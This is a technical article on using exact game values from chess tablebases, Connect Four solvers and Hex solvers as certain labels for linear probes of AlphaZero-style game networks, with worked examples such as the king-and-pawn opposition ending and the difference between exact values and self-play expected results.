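# Exact game values from chess tablebases, Connect Four and Hex as labels for probing game-playing networks

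## Exact values, networks and probes

Chess, Connect Four and Hex are two-player games without chance or hidden information. In such games, every position has a fixed result under perfect play, which is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move. Computers have worked out this result for every position in some of these games and in some endings of larger ones.

Such results can serve as an answer key for research on neural networks. A chess network turns a position into a move through a series of hidden layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. No programmer chose these numbers, and their meaning is far from obvious. Researchers can investigate them by training a small second model, called a probe, to predict some fact about the position from the numbers alone. The answers used to train the probe, called labels, are often a matter of opinion (is White's king safe?) or come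 from another program that can be wrong. A complete solution to a game provides labels that are certainly right.

### The exact value

The exact value of a position is its result when both sides play perfectly, counted from the point of view of the player whose turn it is: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. If the game is over, the rules supply the value. Otherwise one looks a single move ahead. After the move it is the opponent's turn, so the value of the new position is the opponent's value, and whatever is good for the opponent is equally bad for the player who has just moved. That explains the minus sign in the negamax rule:

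V(s) = the maximum, over all legal moves m, of −V(s·m)

Here s is the position and s·m is the position after move m. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes the rule in this form and adds two conditions. A position has to include everything the rules depend on, such as whose turn it is and how often the position has already occurred. The game also has to be finite, since otherwise the calculation might never reach a finished game to start from.

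A small game tree illustrates the rule. Anna is to move and can play a or b. Her opponent Ben then has two possible replies, and the game ends after his reply. For Anna, Ben's replies to a are worth +1 and −1, and his replies to b are worth 0 and +1.

- After a, Ben chooses between −(+1) = −1 and −(−1) = +1. He takes the larger, so the position after a has the value +1 for him.
- After b, he chooses between −0 = 0 and −(+1) = −1. The position after b has the value 0 for him.
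- Anna therefore chooses between −(+1) = −1 and −0 = 0. Her position is a draw, and b is the only move that keeps it.

Two of the four endings are wins for Anna, but they don't help her because Ben can avoid both. If Ben tossed a coin for his replies, Anna's expected result from b would be +0.5, but the exact value would still be 0 because, unlike the expected result, it doesn't depend on who is playing.

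### Three senses of "solved"

People who solve games distinguish three levels of solution, which differ in how many positions they cover.

An ultra-weak solution establishes the value of a game's starting position but may not show how to achieve it. Hex is the standard example. The players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. A draw is impossible, so one player must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second, since an extra stone never does harm in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player has the winning strategy. This proof works on a board of any size but doesn't identify any good moves.

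A weak solution also provides a strategy that achieves the value of the starting position against every defence. It need not give the values of positions that can't arise when that strategy is followed. Jonathan Schaeffer's team weakly solved checkers in 2007 and found that it is a draw with perfect play.

A strong solution gives the value of every position that legal moves can reach. Strong solutions exist for chess endings with up to seven pieces, including kings, and for Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four. Chess as a whole has not been solved at any of the three levels.

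This difference is crucial for labelling because researchers want labels for the positions that networks actually meet, and networks make mistakes on both sides of the board. Takizawa proposes an intermediate notion, the "semi-strong" solution, which covers only the positions that can arise when at least one player plays perfectly. For Connect Four this cuts the number of positions by a factor of roughly nine thousand. The remaining positions are enough for a program that only has to play perfectly, but they leave out much of a collection of games between fallible players, since a game may well have left the covered region after one mistake by each side. Labelling arbitrary positions requires a strong solution or a solver, which is a program that returns the exact value of any position in its range by search or lookup.

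### King and pawn against king

The example throughout is a small chess ending in which White has a king and a pawn and Black has only a king. White wins if the pawn safely reaches the far side of the board, where it becomes a queen. Black cannot win with only a king, but can draw by stopping or capturing the pawn.

In one chess position, the white king is on e5, a white pawn is on e4 directly behind it, and the black king is on e7. (Letters name the columns of the board and numbers the rows, counted from White's side.) The kings face each other with one empty square between them, and neither may step next to the other. Chess players say the side that does not have to move "has the opposition".

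If it is White's turn, the position is a draw. White's own king blocks the pawn, and Black's king guards d6, e6 and f6, so White can only move the king to d5, f5, d4 or f4. If it goes to d5, Black's king moves to d7, and if it goes to f5, Black's king moves to f7, so the kings face each other as before. If White's king retreats, Black's moves forward to e6, in the path of the pawn. Pushing the pawn does not help either. After king to d5, king to d7, a typical continuation is pawn to e5, king to e7; pawn to e6, king to e8; king to d6, king to d8; pawn to e7 with check, king to e8. White can now keep the pawn only by moving the king to e6, which leaves Black with no legal move, and the rules count that as a draw.

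If it is Black's turn, White wins. Each of Black's five legal moves leaves at least one of d6, e6 and f6 unguarded. White's king then moves to an unguarded square, and from any of the three it can escort the pawn to promotion whatever Black does.

With the pieces on the same squares, the label depends on whose turn it is. Under the negamax rule, the value is 0 with White to move and −1 with Black to move, because Black then loses. Counted from White's side, the same two values are 0 and +1. The convention has to be stated with the labels, since mixing the two turns wins into losses in half of the data.

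The Chessprogramming wiki's *KPK* counts 98,304 arrangements in this ending once mirror images are merged, so a complete table at one bit per arrangement takes only 12 kilobytes for each side to move. For larger endings too, programmers usually keep a separate file for each set of pieces and each side to move, according to the same wiki's *Endgame Tablebases*. In the TalkChess forum post *KPK bitbase*, Maarten published a program that fills in the king-and-pawn table, starting from hand-written rules for clear cases and working backwards to the rest. Of the table's 196,608 entries, 111,282 are wins for White, 54,394 are draws and 30,932 are impossible positions, such as those with the kings side by side.

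Maarten's rules give the same result as above for the example, a draw with White to move and a win with Black to move. The backward calculation also supports the win, since it still found all the winning positions when he deleted the rule behind that result and fourteen others. He asked other programmers to confirm his totals, so the exact counts are slightly uncertain.

### An AlphaZero-type agent

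These networks mostly follow a design from DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with no knowledge beyond the rules. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, and lost none.

AlphaZero uses one neural network with two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each move. The value head gives the value estimate, a number between −1 and +1 that rates the position for the player to move. The input is a stack of 8-by-8 grids that record where each kind of piece stands, now and at the seven preceding steps, along with details such as castling rights. AlphaZero turns the board to face the player to move, so the two versions of the king-and-pawn example have quite different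 inputs. With Black to move, the board is the other way round and the lone king counts as the player's own piece.

AlphaZero runs a tree search before each move instead of simply playing the move that the policy head rates highest. During training, it uses 800 simulations per move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play, favouring moves with few visits so far, a high probability from the policy head and a high average value in earlier simulations. The value head evaluates the new position at the end of the line, and the search includes this value in the average for each move that led there. After the simulations, AlphaZero chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one.

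The program starts from random weights and learns only from games against itself, about 44 million of them in chess. Training adjusts the network so that the policy head better predicts the search's choices and the value head better predicts the results of the games.

The search averages over the positions below a move, whereas negamax takes the best reply and ignores the rest. No other part of the procedure applies negamax either. Silver and colleagues argue for averaging because a network's errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree, while a strict best-reply calculation carries the largest error up to the top. AlphaZero also uses no tablebase, although Stockfish does. The only exact values in AlphaZero's training are those of finished games, which the rules score. If the exact value of the king-and-pawn example can be read from the hidden layers of such a network, the network did not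 copy it from a table.

### Linear probes

Choose one hidden layer and write h(s) for the list of numbers, the activations, that it produces for position s. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each possible label k (win, draw or loss):

score(k, s) = w(k) · h(s) + b(k)

The list w(k) holds one weight for every activation, the dot means "multiply pairwise and add up", and b(k) is a constant. To turn the scores into probabilities, one raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

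P(k | s) = exp(score(k, s)) / [exp(score(win, s)) + exp(score(draw, s)) + exp(score(loss, s))]

Training keeps the network frozen and adjusts only the probe's weights and constants to make the correct labels as probable as possible on a set of labelled positions. The researcher then measures how often the probe is right on positions outside that set. If the label is a number, such as the count of moves to checkmate, a single weighted sum w · h(s) + b can predict it directly.

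A linear probe tests whether a layer holds the exact value in a form that a single weighted sum of its activations can extract. This is a stricter test than whether the layer contains the value at all. The position and the side to move determine the exact value, so any layer from which the position can be reconstructed contains it in principle. A sufficiently powerful probe could recover the board and run a solver on it, which a linear probe cannot do.

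The king-and-pawn ending shows why this is a restriction. A linear probe that received only the square of each piece and whose turn it is would add up one number per piece and a fixed bonus or penalty for White having the move. With the kings on e5 and e7, White wins only if Black has to move, so having the move must count against White. With a white king on a1, a pawn on h5 and a black king on d5, having the move must count in White's favour, because the pawn outruns the black king if White moves first but is caught if Black does. One fixed number cannot meet both requirements, so no linear probe on this description can label all four positions correctly.

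If a linear probe on a hidden layer labels these positions correctly, including new ones, then the layers below have combined the turn with the placement of the pieces. This doesn't show whether the network learned that combination in training. Raw percentages can also mislead. White wins about 67% of the possible positions in Maarten's table, so a probe that always answered "White wins" would be right about two times out of three.

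### What a successful probe would leave open

Suppose that a linear probe gives the right label for the e5 position with either side to move, and for thousands of other endings. At least five different quantities are involved, and they are easy to confuse.

With White to move, the exact value is 0. The expected result depends on the players. If Black makes a losing mistake in one game out of five and holds the draw in the others, White scores +0.2 on average. The network's value estimate is the output of its value head, which was trained to match the results of the network's own imperfect games. The decoded value is the probe's output, computed from a hidden layer with weights that the researcher fitted after the network was trained. The value that the network uses is whatever in its activations drives its evaluation and its choice of move. A probe only reads activations, so it cannot show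 by itself that the rest of the network depends on the information it decodes. Testing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the network's output changes as predicted.

Where the network evaluates positions accurately, several of these quantities coincide, so a high probe score for exact values doesn't by itself show how the network evaluates positions. The network may compute the true result of the ending and use it to choose moves. It may represent the true result in a form that its later layers don't use. Or the probe may have found only the network's ordinary estimate, which happens to be right for most of the test positions.

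## How the exact values are computed

Programs solve a whole chess ending at once by working backwards from positions where the game is over. They use this method because chess pieces can return to squares they have left, so positions can recur. In Connect Four and Hex, every move permanently fills a space, so every line of play must end and a program can search forwards from a single position.

### Working backwards from the end of the game

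Chess tablebases are computed by retrograde analysis, which starts from positions where the game is over and works backwards, finding the value of every position in an ending in one run. A program that applied the negamax rule forwards could keep repeating the same positions without ever reaching the end of a game.

King and queen against king has to come before king and pawn against king, because the pawn ending usually turns into it. The program lists every placement of the three pieces with each side to move and strikes out the impossible ones. Next it finds the checkmates, which are the positions where Black is to move, the black king is under attack and Black has no legal move. These are losses for Black. Two rules then carry the results backwards:

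- If the player to move has at least one move to a position that is lost for the opponent, the position is a win.
- If the player to move has legal moves and every one of them leads to a position that is won for the opponent, the position is a loss.

The program applies the rules repeatedly until a pass marks no new positions. In this ending, the last wins it finds are ten moves from checkmate. Every position still unmarked is a draw, because the first rule would have marked it if the player to move could force a win, and the second rule would have marked it if that player could not avoid losing. Both players can therefore keep moving to unmarked positions indefinitely, unless the game ends in a draw first.

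The pawn ending works in the same way but has a different starting point. In Maarten's forum thread, the chess programmer H. G. Muller pointed out that Black cannot be checkmated before the pawn promotes. The first wins are therefore promotions. The program looks up the position after each promotion in the tables it has already finished, and it counts every capture of the pawn as a draw. Five backward steps look like this:

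1. White has the king on d7 and the pawn on e7, the black king is on f6, g6, g7 or g8, and White is to move. White promotes on e8, and the queen table gives a win.
2. The white pieces are on the same squares, the black king is on f7, and Black is to move. The only legal moves are to f6, g6, g7 and g8, which all lead to step 1. Black is lost.
3. The white king is on d6, the pawn on e7 and the black king on f7, with White to move. Promoting at once would lose the new queen, but king to d7 reaches step 2. White wins.
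4. The white king is on d6, the pawn on e7 and the black king on e8, with Black to move. The only legal move is to f7, which leads to step 3. Black is lost.
5. The white king is on d6, the pawn on e6 and the black king on e8, with White to move. Pawn to e7 reaches step 4. White wins.

No pass marks the last of these positions when it is Black's turn, because Black draws with king to d8. The drawn line from the e5 position includes this position. White therefore wins here only when it is White's turn, whereas with the kings on e5 and e7 White wins only when it is Black's turn.

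Maarten's program has an entry for every combination of two sides to move, 24 pawn squares (the other 24 are mirror images) and 64 squares for each king, which makes the 196,608 entries. Hand-written rules settled 42,524 of them as wins and 12,240 as draws before any backward step, leaving 110,912 legal positions open. By the end, 68,758 of these were wins and 42,154 were draws. The whole calculation took less than 55 milliseconds.

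Another programmer in Maarten's thread, lucasart, found the same 111,282 wins as Maarten, but his program stopped finding new results with 37,677 draws and 16,717 positions still unknown. He suspected that his starting rules had missed something. But his draws and unknown positions add up to 54,394, which is Maarten's number of draws, so the unknown positions appear to be the draws that the method finds by elimination.

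A third count, from a run in the forum thread *Endgame tablebase generation for newbies*, differs slightly, with 111,294 wins (12 more than Maarten's) and 28,584 impossible positions (2,348 fewer). Programmers can reasonably differ over which positions to exclude as impossible, but the extra wins may have another cause. A reply in the thread concerns the test for a safe promotion, and an error in that test could make the program record draws as wins.

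### Larger endings

Every capture and every promotion leads to an ending with different pieces, so programs have to generate tables in a fixed order. *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess website Lichess, sets out the order for eight pieces. Endings without pawns come first and depend only on the seven-piece tables, which resolve captures. Endings with one pawn come next, then those with two, and so on up to six.

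Promotions to a rook, bishop or knight make the tables much harder to compute. To solve king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn, a program needs 175 other eight-piece endings. It would need only 8 if pawns always became queens. Players seldom have to choose a lesser piece, but when they do, a table that assumes every pawn becomes a queen gives the wrong result, and the error can spread backwards to earlier positions.

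The checks for such errors have gaps. Ronald de Man wrote the generator for Syzygy, the most widely used tables, and describes it in *tb* under the name syzygy1. The package includes a program that checks finished tables for consistency, mainly to catch hardware faults, but it could not check tables with pawns and equal material on both sides, such as king and pawn against king and pawn. Haworth (2019), in *Chess endgame news*, reported that the checking code has a lot in common with the generating code, and that people were considering independent verification. A mistake about the rules in both programs could pass the consistency check. No one has shown that the tables contain an error of this kind, and for labelling they're far more reliable than any engine's evaluation.

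### What a table stores

The smallest tables store only whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss. That is enough for a probe of the exact value, but not always enough to win a game, because a program with only this information could keep moving between winning positions and never finish. Most tablebases therefore also store a distance, and programmers use three different kinds.

Distance to mate is the number of moves to checkmate. Distance to conversion is the number of moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win. For distance to zeroing, the count also stops at any pawn move that keeps the win. The name refers to the fifty-move rule's counter, which resets to zero after every capture or pawn move.

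Step 5 above shows how much the three distances can differ. White's first move, pawn to e7, is a pawn move that keeps the win, so the distance to zeroing is one half-move (a move by one player). White promotes on the third move, so the distance to conversion is three moves. Checkmate comes up to ten moves later.

The distance to zeroing can also rise as White makes progress. It is one half-move before the pawn moves to e7 and four half-moves after: king to f7, king to d7, any black king move, promotion. A probe trained on this number learns how soon the counter returns to zero, which isn't the same as how close White is to winning.

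A "best move" label can also depend on which distance the table stores. For example, a queen may be able to capture a rook at once and give checkmate on the third move, or ignore the rook and give checkmate on the second. The capture is best by distance to conversion, while the quicker checkmate is best by distance to mate. Both moves win, so their win-draw-loss label is the same.

Syzygy splits the information between two files for each set of pieces. De Man designed the win-draw-loss file for a program to consult constantly during its search, and this file covers both sides to move. The other file holds the distances to zeroing and covers only one side to move. For six-piece endings, the win-draw-loss files take up 68.2 gigabytes and the distance files take up 81.9 gigabytes.

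### The fifty-move rule

A player may claim a draw when both sides have made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Some forced wins take longer than that. Syzygy therefore has five result classes in place of three, and python-chess' *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, the manual page of a programming library that reads the tables, lists the codes and distances:

| Result for the player to move | Code | Distance to zeroing, in half-moves |
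|---|---|---|
| Win | +2 | 1 to 100 |
| Cursed win: forced checkmate, but the opponent can claim a draw first | +1 | more than 100 |
| Draw | 0 | 0 |
| Blessed loss: the other side of a cursed win | −1 | below −100 |
| Loss | −2 | −100 to −1 |

A distance above 100 can mean two things. A value of 120 can mean that White needs 120 half-moves to force the next capture or pawn move. It can also mean that White needs only 20, but a later phase of the win takes too long under the fifty-move rule, so the table adds 100 to distinguish the position from ordinary wins. Anyone who uses these distances as a regression target has to exclude cursed wins and blessed losses or treat them separately.

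The codes are also computed as if the last move had been a capture or a pawn move, which sets the counter to zero. Suppose White has a win but needs 50 half-moves to reach the next capture or pawn move, and 60 have already passed since the last one. The table still gives +2, although Black can claim a draw at half-move 100, before White gets there at 110.

Researchers who take positions from real games can guard against this by adding the counter to the stored distance. If the sum is at most 99, the position is still a win. The limit is 99 rather than 100 because the stored distances can be one half-move too short.

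A cursed win is a win without the fifty-move rule and a draw with it, so it can be labelled either way, and each label is exact for its own set of rules. A network trained on full games has learned under the rule, so counting cursed wins as draws matches its training better. The choice probably affects few positions in smaller endings from real games. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used six-piece tables to find mistakes in games between people, and they considered the effect of the drawing rules on their data negligible. The choice needs more care when positions are sampled evenly from seven-piece tables, because very long wins become more common with more pieces.

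### Seven pieces, and part of eight

Bojun Guo generated the seven-piece Syzygy tables in 2018 with de Man's code, on machines with up to 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes. That is only about 0.35 bits per position, because neighbouring entries often have the same result and compress well. Haworth gives the same count for all positions with up to seven pieces, but the discrepancy hardly matters because the smaller endings make up less than 1% of the total.

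In the longest case, one side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before it loses a piece. The Lomonosov tables, an older seven-piece set, store distances to mate but take up more than 100 terabytes. Most researchers who need seven-piece labels will therefore choose win-draw-loss plus distance to zeroing.

No complete set of eight-piece tables exists. There are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal positions with eight pieces, almost a hundred times as many as with seven. In February 2026 Lichess released a partial set by Marc Bourzutschky, which covers positions with at least one "opposing pair". This is a white pawn and a black pawn that face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote without a capture.

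The restriction saves Bourzutschky most of the work. A move without a capture leaves the pair in place, so it leads to another position in the set, and every capture leads to a seven-piece ending. If the pair are the only pawns, no promotions need to be looked up. The set has about 5 × 10^14 positions and takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). It contains only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions, but Lichess estimates that it includes about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach in practice. Every game starts with eight pairs of opposing pawns, and at least one often survives.

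These tables store the distance to conversion and do not apply the fifty-move rule. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) gives an eight-piece win that takes 584 moves, which is possible only if the players ignore the rule. A data set that combined these labels with Syzygy's would therefore define a win differently for eight-piece positions than for those with seven or fewer. Every eight-piece position in it would also contain a pair of opposing pawns, so a probe for piece count or result could be detecting the pawns instead. The files mark draws and losses with the same special value, so a program that reads them directly has to look up the position with colours reversed to tell which it is.

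Lichess writes that full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon". *Tablebase suggestion* (Nordlandia and syzygy, 2026), a forum discussion from the same month, covers the hardware requirements. De Man, who posts as syzygy, first calculated that the largest tables without pawns would need 37.2 terabytes of memory, then noted that a slower algorithm by Wu and Beal would cut this to 2.32 terabytes. He estimated the total storage at one to two petabytes and guessed that someone will eventually generate all the eight-piece tables, but he was less sure about nine pieces.

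### Connect Four

James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved Connect Four in 1988. The first player wins with perfect play, but only by starting in the middle column. A first disc in either column next to it leads to a draw, and a first disc in any of the four outer columns loses. These solutions settled the game from the empty board but did not provide a lookup table covering all of the game's about 4.53 trillion positions.

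To label particular positions, researchers mostly use a program by Pascal Pons. It applies the negamax rule forwards and uses alpha-beta pruning to skip moves that can no longer affect the result.

Suppose the program searches Anna's small game tree and first finds that her move b is worth 0. It then examines a, starting with the reply that is worth −1 to her. Ben can choose that reply, so a is worth at most −1 to Anna, less than b, and the program can skip his other reply. The result is just as certain as if it had examined everything. In Connect Four, this lets the program skip an enormous number of positions. Pons's program also stores positions it has already evaluated, because different orders of moves often lead to the same board, and it uses a stored list of opening results.

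The program returns a score rather than only a result. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, give the formula for the score of a move m in position s:

score(s, m) = (W × H + 1 − d) / 2, if m wins at once

score(s, m) = −value(s·m), otherwise

W and H are the width and height of the board, so W × H is 42, and d is the number of discs on the board. The value of a position is the highest score among its legal moves, and a full board without a line of four counts as 0. The program rounds fractions down.

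This example calculates a score, with columns labelled a to g and rows numbered from 1 at the bottom. The first player has discs on a1, a2 and g1, the second player has discs on c1, d1 and e1, and the first player is to move. The second player threatens to complete a line at both b1 and f1, and the first player can block only one. If the first player blocks at f1, the board holds seven discs and the second player wins at once with b1. That winning move scores (42 + 1 − 7) / 2 = 18 for the second player. Every other first-player move also allows an immediate win, so the value of the original position is −18 for the first player.

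The sign of a Connect Four score gives the win-draw-loss label, and its size shows when the winner completes the line. Each player has 21 discs, and a score of 18 means that the winner has 18 left, counting the one that completes the line, so the winning disc is number 22 − 18 = 4. The empty board has a score of +1, so against the best defence the first player wins only with the last of their 21 discs.

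A high score is possible only while the board is fairly empty, so a probe can predict part of the score from the number of discs, without any information about who is winning. If the probe is meant to test distance, converting the score into the number of moves left is cleaner.

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) used Pons's program to test game-playing agents in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*. They report that it took less than a second for every position and less than a tenth of a second for most. They call it a "strong oracle" because it gives distances as well as results. The term does not refer to the distinction between strong and weak solutions of a game.

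In 2025, Markus Böck computed a strong solution of Connect Four, a table that stores a win, draw or loss for every position in about 90 gigabytes. He used binary decision diagrams, which represent a huge set of positions as a network of yes-or-no questions and store any repeated part only once. His software adds an alpha-beta search to find distances. Takizawa used a published strong solution as the baseline for measuring how much the semi-strong one saves. Anyone labelling millions of positions may prefer the table, while Pons's program is simpler for a few thousand.

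### Why Hex has no draws

A short argument shows that Hex has only two results. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges, and White the left and right edges. Suppose the board is full and each edge has a border in its owner's colour. A path can then start at the top left corner and run inwards along the lines between the cells, always with black on its left and white on its right.

Exactly three cells meet at each junction, and the walk arrives with a black cell on its left and a white cell on its right. Whatever the colour of the third cell, exactly one line onwards has black on one side and white on the other, so the walk can always continue. It can't return to a junction it has already passed, because at most two lines at a junction separate black from white and the walk has used both. The board is finite, so the walk must leave it at another corner.

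If the path leaves at the top right, the white cells along its right side connect the left edge to the right edge, and White has won. If the path leaves at the bottom left, the black cells along its left side connect the top and bottom edges, and Black has won. The path cannot leave at the bottom right because the colours there are the wrong way round. The players cannot both have won, because their chains would have to cross. The argument fails on a board of squares because four cells meet at each junction and can block each other diagonally.

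### Strategy stealing

In the strategy-stealing proof that the first player wins at Hex, the first player places an extra stone and then follows the second player's supposed winning strategy, with the board reflected so that the edges match. If the strategy calls for the cell where the extra stone already stands, the first player places another stone anywhere, and that stone becomes the new extra stone.

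The argument works only because the empty board looks the same to both players apart from the reflection. Even a single stone breaks that symmetry, and then neither player can take over the other's strategy. The argument therefore provides only one label for each board size, and that label is always the same, whereas a probe needs positions with different results.

There is probably no similar shortcut for arbitrary Hex positions. Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from such a position is PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

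### Virtual connections

Hex solvers label other positions by proving that a player can complete a chain even though some of its cells are still empty. The simplest case is the bridge, in which two black stones do not touch but share two empty neighboring cells. If White takes one of these cells, Black takes the other. Black can therefore connect the stones even if White moves first, and players call this a virtual connection.

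On a board with three rows and three columns, two such connections win the game. Call the columns a to c and the rows 1 to 3 from the top, with each row shifted half a cell to the right of the one above. Black has a stone on the centre cell, b2, and White is to move. The stone touches b1 and c1 in the top row and a3 and b3 in the bottom row. If all four cells are empty and White takes one cell of a pair, Black takes the other. The pairs share no cell, so one white stone cannot attack both, and Black connects top and bottom whatever White does.

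The proof holds whatever the other four cells contain. If Black moved first, there are 19 positions with White to move in which Black holds the centre and the two pairs are empty. The solver can use this one pattern to label all of them as losses for White without playing any of them out.

Solvers build longer connections from shorter ones. Two virtual connections that meet at a stone of the same colour combine into one if they share no empty cells. Solvers also look for connections that Black could complete with one extra move. If Black has several of these between the same two places, White has to play in a cell that all of them use, since otherwise Black can complete one that White has left intact. If no such cell exists, Black already has a virtual connection. If only two or three such cells exist, the solver can ignore all of White's other moves.

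These rules do not find every connection, so when they find none, one may still exist, and the solver has to try moves and look again in the resulting positions. Boige and colleagues used MoHex, a program that uses virtual connections and also removes cells that cannot affect the result or are clearly worse than others. It first searches the lines of play that seem to need the least work to prove. A seven-by-seven board has about 10^22 positions, roughly two billion times as many as Connect Four and too many for a complete table, but MoHex finds the exact value of most positions in less than a minute on average.

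Hex labels still take a lot of computation to produce. Boige and colleagues tested their agents on only 445 Hex positions, compared with two sets of 1,500 positions for Connect Four, and could not sort the Hex positions by difficulty in the same way. MoHex computes whether a position is won or lost, but not how many moves remain until the end. If every move loses, its output can't be used to choose one that loses slowly.

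On larger Hex boards, "solved" usually means that researchers know the result of every opening move. Ryan Hayward and his colleagues solved seven-by-seven boards in 2003 and eight-by-eight boards in 2009. In 2013 Jakub Pawlewicz and Hayward solved nine-by-nine boards and one central opening on a ten-by-ten board. These results label the positions after one stone. Labeling any later position still requires running a solver, and the running time grows steeply with board size.

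### Comparing the labels

An exact value is exact only for the information the solver receives. This makes little difference in Connect Four and Hex, because the board shows everything that matters, including whose turn it is, which follows from the number of pieces if one knows who started. The Hex labels assume play without the swap rule, a common addition that lets the second player take over the first player's opening stone.

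Syzygy chess tablebases exclude positions in which a player may still castle. Their values don't account for how often a position has occurred before, and they are computed with the fifty-move counter at zero. AlphaZero's input includes the seven preceding positions and the castling rights. Two inputs can therefore differ in ways that affect the result and still get the same label.

| Game and source | Label | Distance | Coverage | What "exact" leaves out |
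|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Syzygy tables | Win, cursed win, draw, blessed loss, loss | Half-moves to the next capture or pawn move | All positions with up to seven pieces, except those with castling rights | Repetitions and other move history; castling; the current fifty-move counter |
| Chess, partial eight-piece tables | Win, draw, loss | Moves to checkmate, capture or promotion | About 1.3% of eight-piece positions, all with opposing pawns | Move history; castling; the fifty-move rule altogether |
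| Connect Four, Pons's program | Win, draw, loss, from the sign of the score | Yes, from the size of the score | Any position, on request | Nothing that affects the result |
| Hex on a seven-by-seven board, MoHex | Win, loss | None | Any position, on request, at much greater cost | The swap rule |

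## Exact value and the result a network learns to expect

AlphaZero's value head learns from games with imperfect play, so its target is the expected result of a position rather than the exact value. Even a perfectly trained value head's output would therefore differ from a tablebase's for some positions.

### What the training rewards

Each self-play game ends with a result z, which is +1, 0 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. For every position in the game, Silver and colleagues adjust the network to reduce the loss

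(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the value estimate. The second term pulls the policy head's probabilities p towards the search's choices π, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small. Only the first term sets a target for the value head.

Suppose the same position occurs in many games, with an average result of m. The average of the first term is then

average of (z − v)² = (v − m)² + variance of z

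The variance measures how widely the results scatter and does not depend on v. The loss is therefore smallest when v = m, the expected result under self-play.

Take an exactly drawn position that the player to move wins in 30% of self-play games, draws in 65% and loses in 5%. The expected result is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, and the exact value is 0. The two possible outputs have these average squared errors:

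- v = 0 gives 0.30 × 1 + 0.65 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.35.
- v = 0.25 gives 0.30 × 0.5625 + 0.65 × 0.0625 + 0.05 × 1.5625 = 0.2875.

If a network worked out the exact value and output it, training would push its output away from that value. The 0.25 gap from the tablebase label is not an error under the network's training objective.

No cut-off on the value estimate can fix this, because a position whose exact value is a win also has an expected result of 0.25 if self-play wins it 40% of the time, draws it 45% and loses it 15%. Some networks output separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training!* (2019) reports that the developers of Leela, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, had tried this by June 2019. Such a network could give different outputs for the two positions, but a draw would be the most probable result in both,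 even the won one.

Most positions occur only once in training, so a network has to generalise from similar ones. If it gives the e5 position the same estimate whoever is to move, that estimate is also wrong as a prediction of the expected result, which is what the network was trained to predict. A measured gap from the exact value can therefore include both the network's prediction error and the difference between the expected result and the exact value.

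### When the two numbers meet

If neither player makes a mistake that changes the result, every game from a position ends with that position's exact value, so the expected result equals that value. The expected result therefore approaches the exact value as play approaches perfection, but much faster in some positions than in others. It does so quickly with king and queen against king, where a careless move by the stronger side usually only delays the win, and slowly in a hard draw, where one careless move by the defender loses the game.

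The king-and-pawn example with White to move is a draw of this kind. After White plays king to d5, every Black reply except king to d7 lets White win by bringing the king to d6 or e6.

Suppose a defender needs 20 such moves in a row and finds each with 98% probability. The chance of finding all of them is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the defender loses about a third of the games and has an expected result of −0.33. At 99.9% per move, the expected result is −0.02, although the exact value is 0 in both cases.

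An error rate of 2% can come from the training procedure alone. Self-play programs often choose moves partly at random, so that the games vary. Boige and colleagues give the usual formula for the probability of a move m:

P(m) = N(m)^(1/τ) / sum of N(k)^(1/τ) over all legal moves k

N(m) is the number of times the search visited move m, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of move is. Suppose the search visits a drawing move 784 times and a losing move 16 times. The program then plays the losing move 2% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 0.04% of the time at 0.5.

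AlphaZero also adds noise to the policy head's probabilities during training. According to the option list in Leela Chess Zero's *Unsorted docs from GitHub wiki*, such noise lets the program explore moves known to be bad and is normally off in real play. The network therefore learns to expect the results of games between players weaker than the finished program.

The expected result also depends on training settings unrelated to chess. During test60, one of Leela's main training runs, the developers raised the endgame temperature to 0.75 and later lowered it to 0.45. The exact value of every ending stayed the same, but the expected results the network had to learn presumably shifted. In an experiment called test53, the developers removed the randomness from endgames altogether, and Leela Chess Zero reports that the resulting network was clearly weaker than its predecessor.

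### Targets from one-step negamax

When a program trains on game results, a random blunder near the end changes the label of every earlier position in the game. Boige and colleagues tested a method that avoids this, called approximate value iteration. It uses no tree search in training. At each position s, the program evaluates the position after every legal move m and stores the target

y(s) = the maximum, over all legal moves m, of R(s, m) − γ · v(s·m)

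R(s, m) is the result if move m ends the game and 0 if it doesn't. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ = 1, the formula for y(s) is the negamax rule with the network's estimates replacing the exact values of the next positions. Training reduces the squared error between v(s) and y(s).

In Anna's small game tree, a value head that learns from games where Ben chooses his replies by coin toss will approach +0.5 for move b. The negamax target for b is 0 because it uses Ben's best reply, whatever he actually plays.

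Random moves affect which positions the program visits but don't change the targets, so Boige and colleagues could have their program play 30% of its moves at random. If the estimates became exact (with γ = 1), the targets would be too, and training would have no error left to correct.

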